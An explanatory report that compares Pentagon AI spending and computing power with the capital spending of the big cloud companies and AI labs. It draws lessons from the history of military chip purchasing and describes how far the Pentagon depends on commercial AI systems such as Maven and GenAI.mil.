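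Anthropic raised $65 billion in May and another $81.3 billion in November, in the largest initial public offering on record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The share price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, above the range it had offered investors but below the $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion that Tully had described as the expectation in October. Some of the $81.3 billion may have gone to existing shareholders, since Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) said that they would sell some of the shares and keep the proceeds.

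These four fundraisings total about $279 billion, some of it from suppliers such as Nvidia. That is enough to pay for several years of computing at the labs' recent rates, but their spending commitments are much larger than their recent bills.

### Will it last?

Optimists point first to customer demand. Hood said in October that Microsoft "still [has] demand that exceeds supply", and Jassy expects Amazon to be short of capacity through 2027. Both companies sell computing and have a reason to talk up demand, but sales figures support them. Revenue from Microsoft's Azure cloud grew by 48 percent in the third quarter, and Google's cloud revenue more than doubled. Jassy told investors, "We can fund this plan," and thinks Amazon's cloud business can grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028.

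Anthropic's accounts strengthen the case because they show that its revenue from customers exceeds its computing costs. A year earlier, that would have been hard to argue for any leading lab.

The first doubt concerns the cloud customers. Anthropic has promised at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX, including $44.9 billion to Microsoft by May 2033. Tully counts $630 billion of computing contracts in the prospectus and says Anthropic cannot cancel 70 percent of them by value, or about $441 billion. Kahn, who evidently treats chip leases differently, gives a total of up to $750 billion. In June, Anthropic's own customers had signed up for only about $10.8 billion of future services, and many could cut their use or leave at short notice.

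OpenAI's position is weaker. It has pledged about $600 billion over the five years to 2030, an average of $120 billion a year, which is well over twice its current annual sales pace. If it could not raise the difference, its suppliers would have to find other tenants or cut their own building plans.

Reported profits are a poor guide to whether the spending is earning a return. According to *Amazon postQ* (Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla, 2026), Amazon's second-quarter net income included $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mainly from its investments. Paper gains provide no cash for data centers and can reverse. Meta has no large cloud business to bring in rental income. It says its new Muse models are expensive to run, and that profit depends on making them more than ten times as cost-efficient and building up revenue from them.

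Shareholders have already reacted to some of this spending. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13 percent the day after its October results, the worst day in the company's history. The fall was a reaction to slower growth in its search business as well as to AI spending. Microsoft's and Meta's shares rose after their results.

Delays are a more immediate limit on spending than a loss of confidence. Late deliveries from suppliers pushed some of Microsoft's spending from 2026 into 2027. IREN has also postponed its target of more than $4 billion in annualized AI cloud revenue to 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). A shortage of electricity would probably have a similar effect at first, since a company cannot use chips it cannot power. Such delays lower one year's total and raise the next year's, unless they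 last long enough for customers to give up.

The optimistic case is stronger for 2027 because the companies have signed for much of the equipment, customers are waiting for it, and the companies plan to spend more even after a bad week in the stock market. After 2027, the doubts are more persuasive. An increase from about $730 billion to $1 trillion would add $270 billion a year, more than four times the four companies' combined free cash flow. They would need much more cash from their operations, or from lenders and shareholders. Their long commitments would slow any spending cuts but also make them more painful. Even if the four companies halved their 2026 capex, they would still spend well over $350 billion a year, about 45 percent more than in 2024.

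## How large is the gap in dollars and computing power?

The four hyperscalers expect to spend about $730 billion on capital projects in 2026, at the midpoint of their forecasts. The Pentagon's $46 billion request for AI computing is 6.3 percent of that. In the third quarter, the companies spent about $2.3 billion a day, or $46 billion every 20 days. The Pentagon's signed AI contracts are worth roughly $2.4 billion to $2.9 billion a year, which is less than half a percent of the companies' capital spending, or a little over one day of it.

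The overall defense budget is larger than the companies' capex. The Senate's draft of the regular defense bill totals $1,072.7 billion, almost one and a half times as much. The Senate Appropriations Committee puts that defense budget at 3.22 percent of US gross domestic product. The companies' capex would be about 2.2 percent, though they spend part of it abroad.

### How the definitions change the ratio

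The table compares several measures of Pentagon spending with the companies' total capex and with the part that probably goes to AI, an estimated $480 billion to $650 billion.

| Pentagon measure | Amount | Share of all capex | Share of AI capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts described as AI, per year | $2.4 to $2.9 billion | 0.3 to 0.4% | 0.4 to 0.6% |
| AI and joint command and control, FY2027, without the computing plan | $12.5 billion | 1.7% | 1.9 to 2.6% |
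| Autonomy, FY2026 request | $13.4 billion | 1.8% | 2.1 to 2.8% |
| AI computing plan, FY2027 request | $46.0 billion | 6.3% | 7.1 to 9.6% |
| AI and joint command and control, FY2027 request | $58.5 billion | 8.0% | 9.0 to 12.2% |
| The same, plus drones and other autonomous systems | $112.5 billion | 15.4% | 17.3 to 23.4% |
| All research and development, FY2027 request | $210.4 billion | 29% | 32 to 44% |
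| Regular defense bill, Senate draft for FY2027 | $1,072.7 billion | 147% | 165 to 223% |

The research and development figure comes from GovCIO Media's *FY27 Budget Maps Out Plans for Federal IT Modernization*, which gives $144.9 billion for the year before. It is a generous measure of AI spending because the account also pays to develop aircraft, missiles and other military equipment. The Pentagon identifies only $2.2 billion of its FY2027 request as AI research and development, about 1 percent of the larger figure. Anthropic alone spent more than four times that $2.2 billion on research computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. The Pentagon would need to be funding a great deal of unlabeled AI research to close that gap.

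Adding drones nearly doubles the FY2027 total. Removing the vehicles from the FY2026 autonomy request leaves $1.2 billion for software and networking, equal to 0.2 percent of the companies' capex.

The Pentagon's share is even smaller without money that Congress has not provided. Excluding the computing plan, the FY2027 request for AI and command systems is $12.5 billion, or 1.7 percent of capex. In late November, that money still depended on passage of a defense bill, so only the signed contracts strictly count as money already committed.

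The 6.3 percent figure also overstates the Pentagon's relative spending because it compares several years of Pentagon money with one year of the companies' spending. If officials spread the $46 billion evenly over four years, about as long as the 2025 reconciliation law gave them to commit its funds, they would spend $11.5 billion a year. That is 1.6 percent of the companies' 2026 capex and 1.2 percent of the $1 trillion that Fitzgerald expects in 2027.

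Under every definition, the companies spend far more on AI than the Pentagon does. Their AI spending is at least four times what the Pentagon requested for AI, command systems and drones together, and at least 160 times what it commits each year under contracts described as AI. Even if the contract search missed half the real spending, the second ratio would still be above 80.

The regular defense bill also exceeds the companies' 2026 capex under every definition, but that may not last. Most of the bill's fiscal year falls in 2027, and Fitzgerald's guess for 2027 capex is only 7 percent below the Senate's figure for the bill. Congress may also settle on less than the Senate proposed.

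The ratio of Pentagon to private AI spending cannot be calculated precisely, mainly because the Pentagon figure is uncertain. Counting only AI capex on the private side raises the ratio by half at most, while moving from signed contracts to the widest AI and drone request on the Pentagon side raises it about 40-fold. Writers who disagree about the size of the gap therefore probably disagree about what counts as Pentagon AI spending, including whether a request does.

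### What $46 billion would buy

Electrical power is a more physical measure of an AI data center than price. IT power is the electricity the computing equipment can draw. Total facility power also includes cooling and other overhead, so it is typically 20 to 50 percent higher.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the size and cost of data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Methodology* puts the full cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power: $26 billion for servers and networks, and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility connections. At that price, $46 billion would buy about 1.2 gigawatts.

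Other estimates range from $35 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) gives $35 billion from the broker Bernstein and $50 billion to $60 billion from Nvidia, though Bernstein thought Nvidia's figure was based on later chips. The electronics manufacturer Foxconn puts the cost at up to $47 billion with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Epoch AI has lowered its estimate from $44 billion to the present $38 billion. At these prices, the Pentagon's money would buy 0.8 to 1.3 gigawatts.

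The real system would probably be smaller than 1.2 gigawatts. Only $29.5 billion of the request is for data centers and their first chips. That would buy just under 0.8 gigawatts at Epoch AI's price. Hardened buildings at several sites should also cost more per gigawatt than one huge commercial campus. Discounts might offset some of that. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of some 470 systems worldwide, notes that public projects often get larger discounts on hardware than companies do.

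Even the full 1.2 gigawatts would only about match the largest site operating today, SpaceX's Colossus 2 data center in Memphis, which has 1,246 megawatts of IT power by Epoch AI's latest estimate. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed it at 946 megawatts in early November, behind an Amazon site that Anthropic uses. The difference could be new capacity or a better estimate, since Epoch AI expects about one in five of its power figures to be off by a factor of more than 1.4. In the same ranking, Epoch AI projects that a Microsoft site in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

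Power is an imperfect measure of computing because newer chips do more work per watt, so Epoch AI also counts in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes as the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The largest sites with Nvidia chips have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. At that ratio, the Pentagon's 1.2 gigawatts would support about 1.4 million.

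By the standards of a year ago, that is a lot. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what the leading developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3 to 2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0 to 2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8 to 1.7 million |
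| Meta's AI lab | 1.0 million | 0.6 to 1.6 million |
| SpaceX's AI lab | 0.6 million | 0.6 to 0.7 million |

A fully funded plan would put the Pentagon between Anthropic and DeepMind on that list. Spending equal to 6 percent of the hyperscalers' capex would be enough because the labs use only part of the world's AI chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of roughly 20 million that chipmakers had sold, according to Epoch AI. However, the Pentagon would spread its computing power over many sites and users, while a lab can devote a large part of its computing power to a few models.

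OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the AI chips it makes with Google. The Pentagon's entire system would equal about nine weeks of those shipments.

Total AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to the same collection. At that rate, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would become about 52 million by the end of 2026. The Pentagon's 1.4 million would then be just under 3 percent of the total and would equal about 16 days of that year's additions. This rough estimate is close to the 20 days from the dollar comparison.

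### Buying once and paying every year

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, slightly more than the Pentagon's whole request. OpenAI's spending covers a single year of computing, whereas most of the Pentagon's would buy equipment that lasts several years.

The system's purchase price is easier to compare with OpenAI's annual bill when it is spread over the equipment's life. Epoch AI estimates that a hyperscaler pays about $8.5 billion a year to own and run a site with 1 gigawatt of IT power, including each year's share of the construction and chip costs. At that rate, a 1.2-gigawatt system would cost around $10 billion a year, a fifth of OpenAI's bill. The gap in computing power is somewhat narrower, because the firms that rent computing to OpenAI charge more than it costs them to provide.

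The yearly cost depends heavily on how long the chips last. It rises to about $13 billion per gigawatt if the operator has to replace them after three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. Electricity costs much less, about $0.6 billion a year at the prices and usage that Epoch AI assumes, although Foxconn expects roughly $1.3 billion for a site with Nvidia's newest chips.

The Pentagon could probably afford the power bills for a system it already owned. Keeping the system up to date would cost more, at several billion dollars a year averaged over the life of the chips. That is more than the department now commits to all its contracts described as AI.

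### Governments' share of AI computers

Governments owned the leading machines until recently. In January 2019, the most powerful AI supercomputer was Summit, at the Energy Department's Oak Ridge laboratory, with hardware worth about $200 million. By March 2025, the most powerful was xAI's first Colossus, with hardware worth an estimated $7 billion and more than 50 times Summit's performance.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that companies' share of the computing power it covers rose from under 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent, and the rest has mixed ownership. The performance of the leading public systems grew 1.9-fold a year, while that of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold, a difference that compounds to about eightfold over six years.

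The Pentagon's share must be well below 15 percent, because that figure covers every government and university in the world. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers only 10 to 20 percent of the systems that meet its definition, and governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true public share is probably lower than 15 percent. The shift toward companies is too large for the missing data to explain, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

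The largest known public system, El Capitan, had the computing power of roughly 44,000 H100s, or 22 percent of the first Colossus's. It belongs to Lawrence Livermore, an Energy Department laboratory that works on nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's budget therefore excludes some of the government's military computing, although adding El Capitan would barely change any of the ratios above.

Against that baseline, the computing plan is very large, since its 1.4 million H100-equivalents would equal more than 30 times the computing power of El Capitan. A purchase that large for the government can still be a minor one for the chip market. Much of the disagreement about whether $46 billion is "a lot" comes from making only one of these comparisons.

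The government owns a small share of AI computing power, but agencies can use more by renting it through cloud services. Most of what they could rent belongs to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

### Does the comparison mislead?

Even if these figures are accurate, a critic could object that they compare a customer with its suppliers. The Pentagon does not serve a billion chatbot users or have to invent the models it uses. As a customer, it needs to know the price of the finished product. Similarly, an airline spends far less than Boeing on designing aircraft, but this does not leave it short of aircraft.

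The Pentagon avoids a large expense by buying access to AI models instead of building them. About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and training, and the other half to serving users, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI can spread the cost of research and training across all its customers, so the Pentagon pays only a small part of it. To build an equivalent model alone, the Pentagon would have to pay for all of that work.

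Prices for a given level of performance are also falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $77 million in a year and $6 million in two. The rate varies widely with the level of performance, and another Epoch AI summary gives a range of 9-fold to 900-fold for the cost of running a model.

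This is a strong objection to using the ratio to measure what the military can do. If the Pentagon wants AI to sort maintenance records or summarize reports, and today's models already do that well enough, a modest budget will soon buy all the AI it needs for those tasks, however large the companies' capital spending is.

The objection is weaker for work against an opponent, such as cyber operations. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models in cyber ability by only six to seven months. By the time a capability becomes cheap, the Pentagon's opponents may have it too. Staying ahead requires the newest models, even when last year's performance is available at a thirteenth of the price.

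Cheaper AI also does little to narrow the relative gap between the two sides. If the price falls 13-fold for everyone, an organization with a sixteenth of the money can still run only about a sixteenth as much AI. Buyers have responded to lower prices by using much more AI. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that usage is growing faster than costs are falling, so total spending keeps rising. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 is about three times its 2025 budget.

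The other reply to the critic is that a low price helps the Pentagon only if developers will sell to it. A developer may refuse a military use or attach conditions the Pentagon dislikes. It could well have no spare capacity either, since Axios found that the industry could not meet full demand even with record capital spending. Government-owned data centers would help only with the capacity shortage.

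If its contract allowed, the Pentagon might be able to keep a copy of a commercial model on its own servers and go on using it after a dispute, but the copy would stop improving. If the price of the same performance fell 13-fold over the following year, the Pentagon could end up paying up to 13 times as much as other customers for it. Running the copy on newer chips would reduce some of that difference. The faster prices fall, the more the Pentagon would lose by being cut off from new models.

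How much this matters depends on how many sellers there are. Five American developers each had at least half a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the Pentagon would still have alternatives if one of them refused. It would find it much harder to avoid a condition that all five insisted on. The Pentagon could in principle use open-weight models instead, but the strongest one on Epoch AI's cyber measure comes from Z.ai, a Chinese company, and the US military is unlikely to want to depend on it.

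## What happened when the military became a minor buyer of computer chips?

In 1962 the US government bought all the integrated circuits that American companies shipped, but by 1978 it bought only about a tenth. An integrated circuit, or computer chip, combines many electronic components on one piece of semiconductor material, usually silicon. Military and space agencies were the first customers, and their share of purchases shrank as the industry grew. The case can therefore be used to test how much influence a buyer keeps once its market share is small.

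### From only customer to minor customer

*Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) reproduces the economist John Tilton's 1971 figures for the 1960s. *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011) gives shares for the 1970s. "Government" covers the Pentagon, NASA and a few other agencies.

| Year | US shipments of integrated circuits | Government purchases | Government share |
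|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% |
| 1963 | $16 million | $15 million | 94% |
| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | 72% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% |
| 1974 | $1,204 million | about $241 million | 20% |
| 1978 | $2,080 million | about $208 million | 10% |

Government purchases of chips rose almost 30-fold between 1962 and 1968, but commercial demand grew faster. Two series show the government's share falling steeply, though the figure for any one year is rough. For 1965, one series gives 72 percent and the other, which Mowery uses, gives 55 percent.

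The armed services tried but failed to invent the chip. The Army alone spent $26 million between 1957 and 1963 on a rival way of shrinking electronics. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first working integrated circuit in 1958 without government money, though with military customers in mind. The Air Force then gave the company a $1.15 million contract to develop it.

Private buyers were skeptical of integrated circuits. IBM, the semiconductor firms' largest private customer, decided against using them in its new line of computers. NASA chose them for the Apollo guidance computer in 1962, and soon afterward the Air Force chose them for the Minuteman II missile. By 1965 the missile program was the largest single user of integrated circuits, according to JEDEC, the industry's standards body.

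These orders mattered because chips became cheaper as factories gained experience. Tilton found that each doubling of cumulative output cut production costs by 20 to 30 percent. After ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase in output, making a chip would cost between 3 and 11 percent of the original cost. The government paid the high early prices, and commercial buyers arrived once prices had fallen.

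### What the early orders bought

In the middle and late 1950s, the military paid roughly twice as much as private customers for semiconductor devices. In return, it could insist on parts that survived heat, vibration and radiation. Its demand for devices that worked across a wider temperature range helped move the industry from germanium to silicon, which is still the standard material.

The military also required a second source, meaning another American company that could make an interchangeable part. This rule protected weapons programs if a supplier failed, and it spread know-how through the industry because firms had to share designs and manufacturing knowledge with competitors. The Pentagon was also willing to buy from newcomers. In 1959, new firms received 22 percent of federal semiconductor research contracts but made 63 percent of the industry's sales.

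Government research money added to the effect of military orders. The National Academies cite an estimate that the government directly or indirectly funded 40 to 45 percent of the industry's research from the late 1950s to the early 1970s. In *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, Robert Noyce of Fairchild, a co-inventor of the chip, wrote that an initial $2 million of government money had grown into about $100 million of research spending, most of it by companies. He thought the promise of a market had drawn in the additional money. Fairchild sold chips to the military, so Noyce had reason to credit it generously, but Mowery similarly compares the prospect of a large military contract to a prize.

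This influence cost the government little. From 1962 to 1968, it spent about $400 million on integrated circuits, a little under half of everything the industry shipped. It didn't need a majority of the wider semiconductor market either, and its share there peaked at 48 percent in 1960. It had influence because it was the main customer for the newest product when few others wanted it, and because it knew exactly what it needed.

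### Why the military fell behind

As commercial sales grew, chipmakers lost interest in military work. The Pentagon ordered small, unpredictable quantities, demanded special testing, and wanted the same part to stay available for the whole life of a weapon, which could be decades. Makers of computers and calculators bought far more chips and had fewer special requirements.

By the late 1970s, the chips in newly deployed military equipment were at least ten years behind those on the commercial market, and the gap was growing, according to the VHSIC Program Office's *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (1990). The Pentagon's small market share was only part of the reason, and a larger budget would not have fixed the rest. Mowery also blames slow military procurement, and Slomovic thinks officials had become less willing to take risks on new technologies and companies.

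### Trying to catch up

From 1980 to 1990, the Pentagon's Very High Speed Integrated Circuits (VHSIC) program paid companies to develop two generations of advanced chips for weapons and to get them into use quickly. Mowery gives the original budget as slightly more than $200 million. By May 1985 the expected cost had risen from $339 million to $781 million, according to Congress's audit agency, GAO (1985). The final cost was about $918 million.

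Most of the increase that GAO described came from a 1982 decision to subsidize the manufacture of the new chips and their use in weapons. Officials feared that companies would not keep making the chips without orders, and that weapon designers would not order them while they were new and expensive. The early chips cost about $5,000 each, and fewer than 2 percent of those manufactured worked. GAO thought the Pentagon should first finish and test the chips, and advised against another $62 million in subsidies for weapon designers, but Congress moved to increase the funding.

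By the end of 1984, the six main contractors had produced only about half of their 29 planned chip types. They eventually delivered all of them, and three of the contractors went on to make a smaller, faster generation. Getting the chips into weapons was harder. Slomovic found in 1988 that only one aircraft, the F-111D, was receiving them. At the end of that year, the VHSIC Program Office's *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (1988) listed more than 60 weapon projects that were adopting the technology without program funding, but most were still in development.

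Mowery judges that VHSIC failed to meet its objectives. Leonard Weisberg, who had designed the program and later worked for Honeywell, one of its main contractors, estimated that it made advanced military chips available three to five years earlier. Both could be right, since the program could have sped up military chips without reaching its goal of matching or beating the commercial market. It spent an average of about $92 million a year, while Intel alone was selling about $2 billion a year by 1988. Intel had refused to take part, partly because security rules might have restricted its commercial sales.

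VHSIC's clearest success was VHDL, a computer language for describing chip designs. The Pentagon required it for new custom chips from late 1988, and the commercial industry adopted it as a standard. A common language also helped companies that never sold to the military, because it made designs easier to test and to transfer between firms. A small buyer may influence an industry more by promoting standards than by subsidizing products, if larger customers want the standards too.

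The Pentagon later paid to strengthen the commercial chip industry. From 1987, the government supplied half of the $200 million annual budget of SEMATECH, a research consortium of leading American chipmakers. Its supporters argued that military orders alone could no longer sustain the industry. American firms regained market share in the early 1990s, but Mowery attributes much of that gain to the decline of their Japanese rivals.

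### The Trusted Foundry

By the 2000s most chip manufacturing had moved to Asia, and the Pentagon feared that foreign factories could tamper with its chips or steal the designs. In 2004 the Pentagon and the National Security Agency created the Trusted Foundry program. (A foundry makes chips to other organizations' designs.) *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak 2015), GAO testimony to Congress, states that they chose IBM without competition because no other US-based company could meet their needs for secure, advanced chips.

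The Pentagon had approved 63 other suppliers by August 2014, but none could replace IBM for the most advanced work. Two months later, IBM announced it was giving up chip manufacturing. It paid GlobalFoundries, a foreign-owned company, to take the unprofitable business, according to a 2017 article by the Navy's NSWC Crane. A decade of military orders had evidently not made the business worth keeping. An advisory board had urged the Pentagon in 2005 to plan for such problems, but Mak said the Pentagon still had no near-term alternative.

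GlobalFoundries took over the contract, which produced less than 2 percent of its revenue, according to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Trusted State-of-the-Art Foundry Access* (2018). Either side could end the contract each year. In August 2018 the company abandoned its next generation of chips. An industry and government working group had earlier warned that a lack of approved factories for the most advanced chips could "precipitate a crisis", as quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *A Crisis in DoD's Trusted Foundry Program*.

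The Potomac Institute thought GlobalFoundries might well leave the program, but the company kept supplying the military. A $400 million order raised its contract's value to $1.1 billion, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DMEA asks Globalfoundries to continue providing trusted microelectronics for trusted military applications*. A later ten-year agreement could be worth up to $3.1 billion, but the initial commitment was only $17.3 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries Lands $3.1 Billion 10-Year U.S. Government Contract*. The Pentagon could still pay for access to existing factories, but its orders were too small to keep IBM in the business or GlobalFoundries at the leading edge.

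As a remedy, the institute proposed splitting production between two plants. A commercial factory would make the transistors, and a secure government plant would add the wiring that connects them. The government could then change commercial suppliers without giving up control of the final design, and would avoid the cost of building and updating a complete factory.

### Who pays for American research

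The shift in chips was part of a much wider shift in research funding. Federal funding of research and development peaked at 1.86 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in 1964, according to NCSES, the statistics center of the National Science Foundation (NSF). GDP was about $686 billion that year, which puts federal funding near $12.8 billion, or two-thirds of the $19.1 billion the country spent on research and development.

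Business funding for research overtook federal funding in the 1980s, according to an NSF announcement of 2021 figures. In the latest estimates, from NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, business paid for about 75 percent of research in 2024 and the federal government for about 19 percent. Federal funding had nearly doubled since 1964, from $78 billion to $148 billion in 2017 dollars. As with chips, the government's share fell mainly because companies increased their spending much faster.

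Federal funding for research inside companies fell from a peak of $54 billion in 1987 to $28 billion in 2024, measured in 2017 dollars. This funding is a better guide to the government's influence over industry than total federal research funding, because much of that total goes to universities and the government's own laboratories.

The government is still the largest funder of basic research, the earliest stage of research and development. It paid for 40 percent of basic research in 2024, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026*. In AI, however, American businesses spent $65 billion on research and development in 2023, about 30 times the amount identified for AI research and development in the Pentagon's FY2027 request.

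### How well does the comparison fit AI?

By market share, the Pentagon is in a weaker position with AI developers than it was with chipmakers in the 1980s, when the military still bought about 7 percent of semiconductors. Even if all the money the Pentagon commits to AI contracts each year went to OpenAI and Anthropic, it would equal about 3 percent of their combined annual revenue at recent quarterly rates.

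The Pentagon was also never the main early buyer of frontier AI, though it did fund research. In 1983 DARPA, its research agency, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over a decade on advanced computers and machine intelligence. The plans included a self-driving land vehicle and an automated assistant for pilots. The initiative advanced several technologies but fell well short of the general machine intelligence it sought, and it didn't lead to a military market large enough to support an AI industry. Today's labs grew with money from investors and commercial customers, so the Pentagon had no chance to set their standards by placing their first large orders.

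Military chips fell behind commercial ones partly because they had to survive conditions that commercial chips did not. An AI model that summarizes reports needs much less adaptation, so the military can often use nearly the same product as everyone else. A ten-year lag in AI is unlikely unless the Pentagon is very slow to approve new models for classified work.

Replacing a supplier is harder in AI than in chips. Under the second-source rule, another company could make a chip that worked identically in the same missile. Two labs' models behave differently even when they are equally capable, and a true second source would require a lab to give its model to a competitor. Running one lab's model on two companies' clouds protects the Pentagon if a cloud fails, but not if it has a dispute with the lab. With only a handful of American developers at the frontier, the Pentagon's practical substitute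 is to design software that can switch models and to test the alternatives in advance.

The largest difference is that a lab running its AI model as an online service can still change the model, limit its uses or cut off access after the sale. A chip in a missile keeps working whatever its manufacturer later decides, and the manufacturer has no say in where the missile goes. The military can also buy a lifetime supply of a chip before production ends, as it did with some GlobalFoundries chips. IBM's exit took about nine months from announcement to completion, and another company then took over the factories and the contract. If a lab withdrew a hosted model, the Pentagon might get no notice unless its contract required it, and it would have no stockpile.

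## How far does the Pentagon depend on commercial AI models?

The Pentagon relies on private companies at every layer of its AI systems, but it can replace some much more easily than others. In 2026 it signed up several developers of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It still depends on one company, Palantir, for the software that connects those models to much of its battlefield data.

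### From chip to user

A soldier who puts a question to an AI system uses several companies' products at once.

| Layer | Who supplies it | Who owns it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Mainly Nvidia, plus cloud companies that design their own | Usually the cloud company |
| Cloud | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle | The cloud company, which rents computing to the Pentagon |
| Language model | OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic (which the Pentagon is dropping) | The developer, which charges for access |
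| Application | Palantir, in the case of the Maven Smart System | Palantir, which sells the Pentagon licenses |
| User | Military and civilian staff | They work for the Pentagon |

The four cloud companies share a 2022 contract worth up to $9 billion, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The chip, cloud and model layers also overlap. Google designs chips, rents out computing power and develops the Gemini models. OpenAI rents computing power from Microsoft and Oracle, so the Pentagon could switch model suppliers and still depend on the same cloud company.

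The Maven Smart System is the best-documented example of how the layers fit together. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to bring AI to the battlefield. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. The system puts drone video, radar, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces on one map. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources.

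CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how someone might use the system to choose a target and order a strike. Computer-vision models, which recognize objects in images, scan live video and draw yellow boxes around possible targets. A person checks the labels. An algorithm then uses distance, fuel and time to rank the aircraft or other weapons that could make the strike. The user picks one and can order the strike from the same screen.

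Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, a layer within Maven, lets users ask a commercial language model questions in ordinary language and give it documents to analyze. The model can look for patterns across thousands of detections, help interpret an opponent's intentions and suggest courses of action. Anthropic's Claude was the first model used for this because no other frontier lab had put its models on classified networks. A commercial model can therefore influence what a commander considers, although other software finds the targets and a person orders the strike.

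An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it another five times faster. Taken literally, these figures mean that losing the language models would cut Maven's speed by 80 percent but leave it ten times faster than the old methods. Both numbers are rough at best, and the official's agency was responsible for producing the computer-vision models.

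Losing Palantir's software would do more damage, because the Pentagon would lose the map, the data connections and the strike planning. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said Maven had already replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026). Maven's users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). During the war with Iran, Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

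Toh and Mullins (2026) point out in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that taxpayers paid for Maven's development, but Palantir owns the platform. Spending on Maven understates the Pentagon's dependence on it. The FY2027 request for Maven and a companion system is $2.3 billion, a twentieth of the Pentagon's request for AI computing.

### The agreements with AI developers

The contracts for the models themselves are smaller still. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The companies were to develop AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, for national security work. At its recent pace, OpenAI takes in $200 million in about two days.

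In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff commercial chatbots for unclassified work, including sensitive documents that fall short of secret. It began with Gemini and added military versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on August 31, 2026. The number of users grew quickly:

- **December 2025:** 80,000 people at the Pentagon were using AI, according to DefenseScoop (2026).
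- **February 2026:** more than 1 million had used GenAI.mil, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*.
- **August 2026:** 1.7 million had used it, out of a workforce of 3 million, according to Fortune (2026).
- **September 2026:** more than 2 million used it in a single week, according to Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

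The September figure for one week is higher than the August figure for the entire period since the platform launched. Either use jumped after the platform added ChatGPT and Grok, or the Pentagon changed how it counts use.

User counts are a weak measure of dependence, because someone who tried the Pentagon's AI site once counts as much as someone who works in it all day. In May the Pentagon reported 1.3 million users and "tens of millions of prompts" over five months. That is roughly 15 to 70 prompts per user, so the average user could probably have done without the site.

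In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an official who praised the technology in general said that work that takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes at home with Claude, which the official pays for. The official attributed the difference partly to GenAI.mil's lack of access to email and to not being able to build agents on it. However, the Pentagon had already counted hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform by May. The official and the Pentagon may mean different things by "agent", which can refer to anything from a saved set of instructions to a program that works unsupervised for hours.

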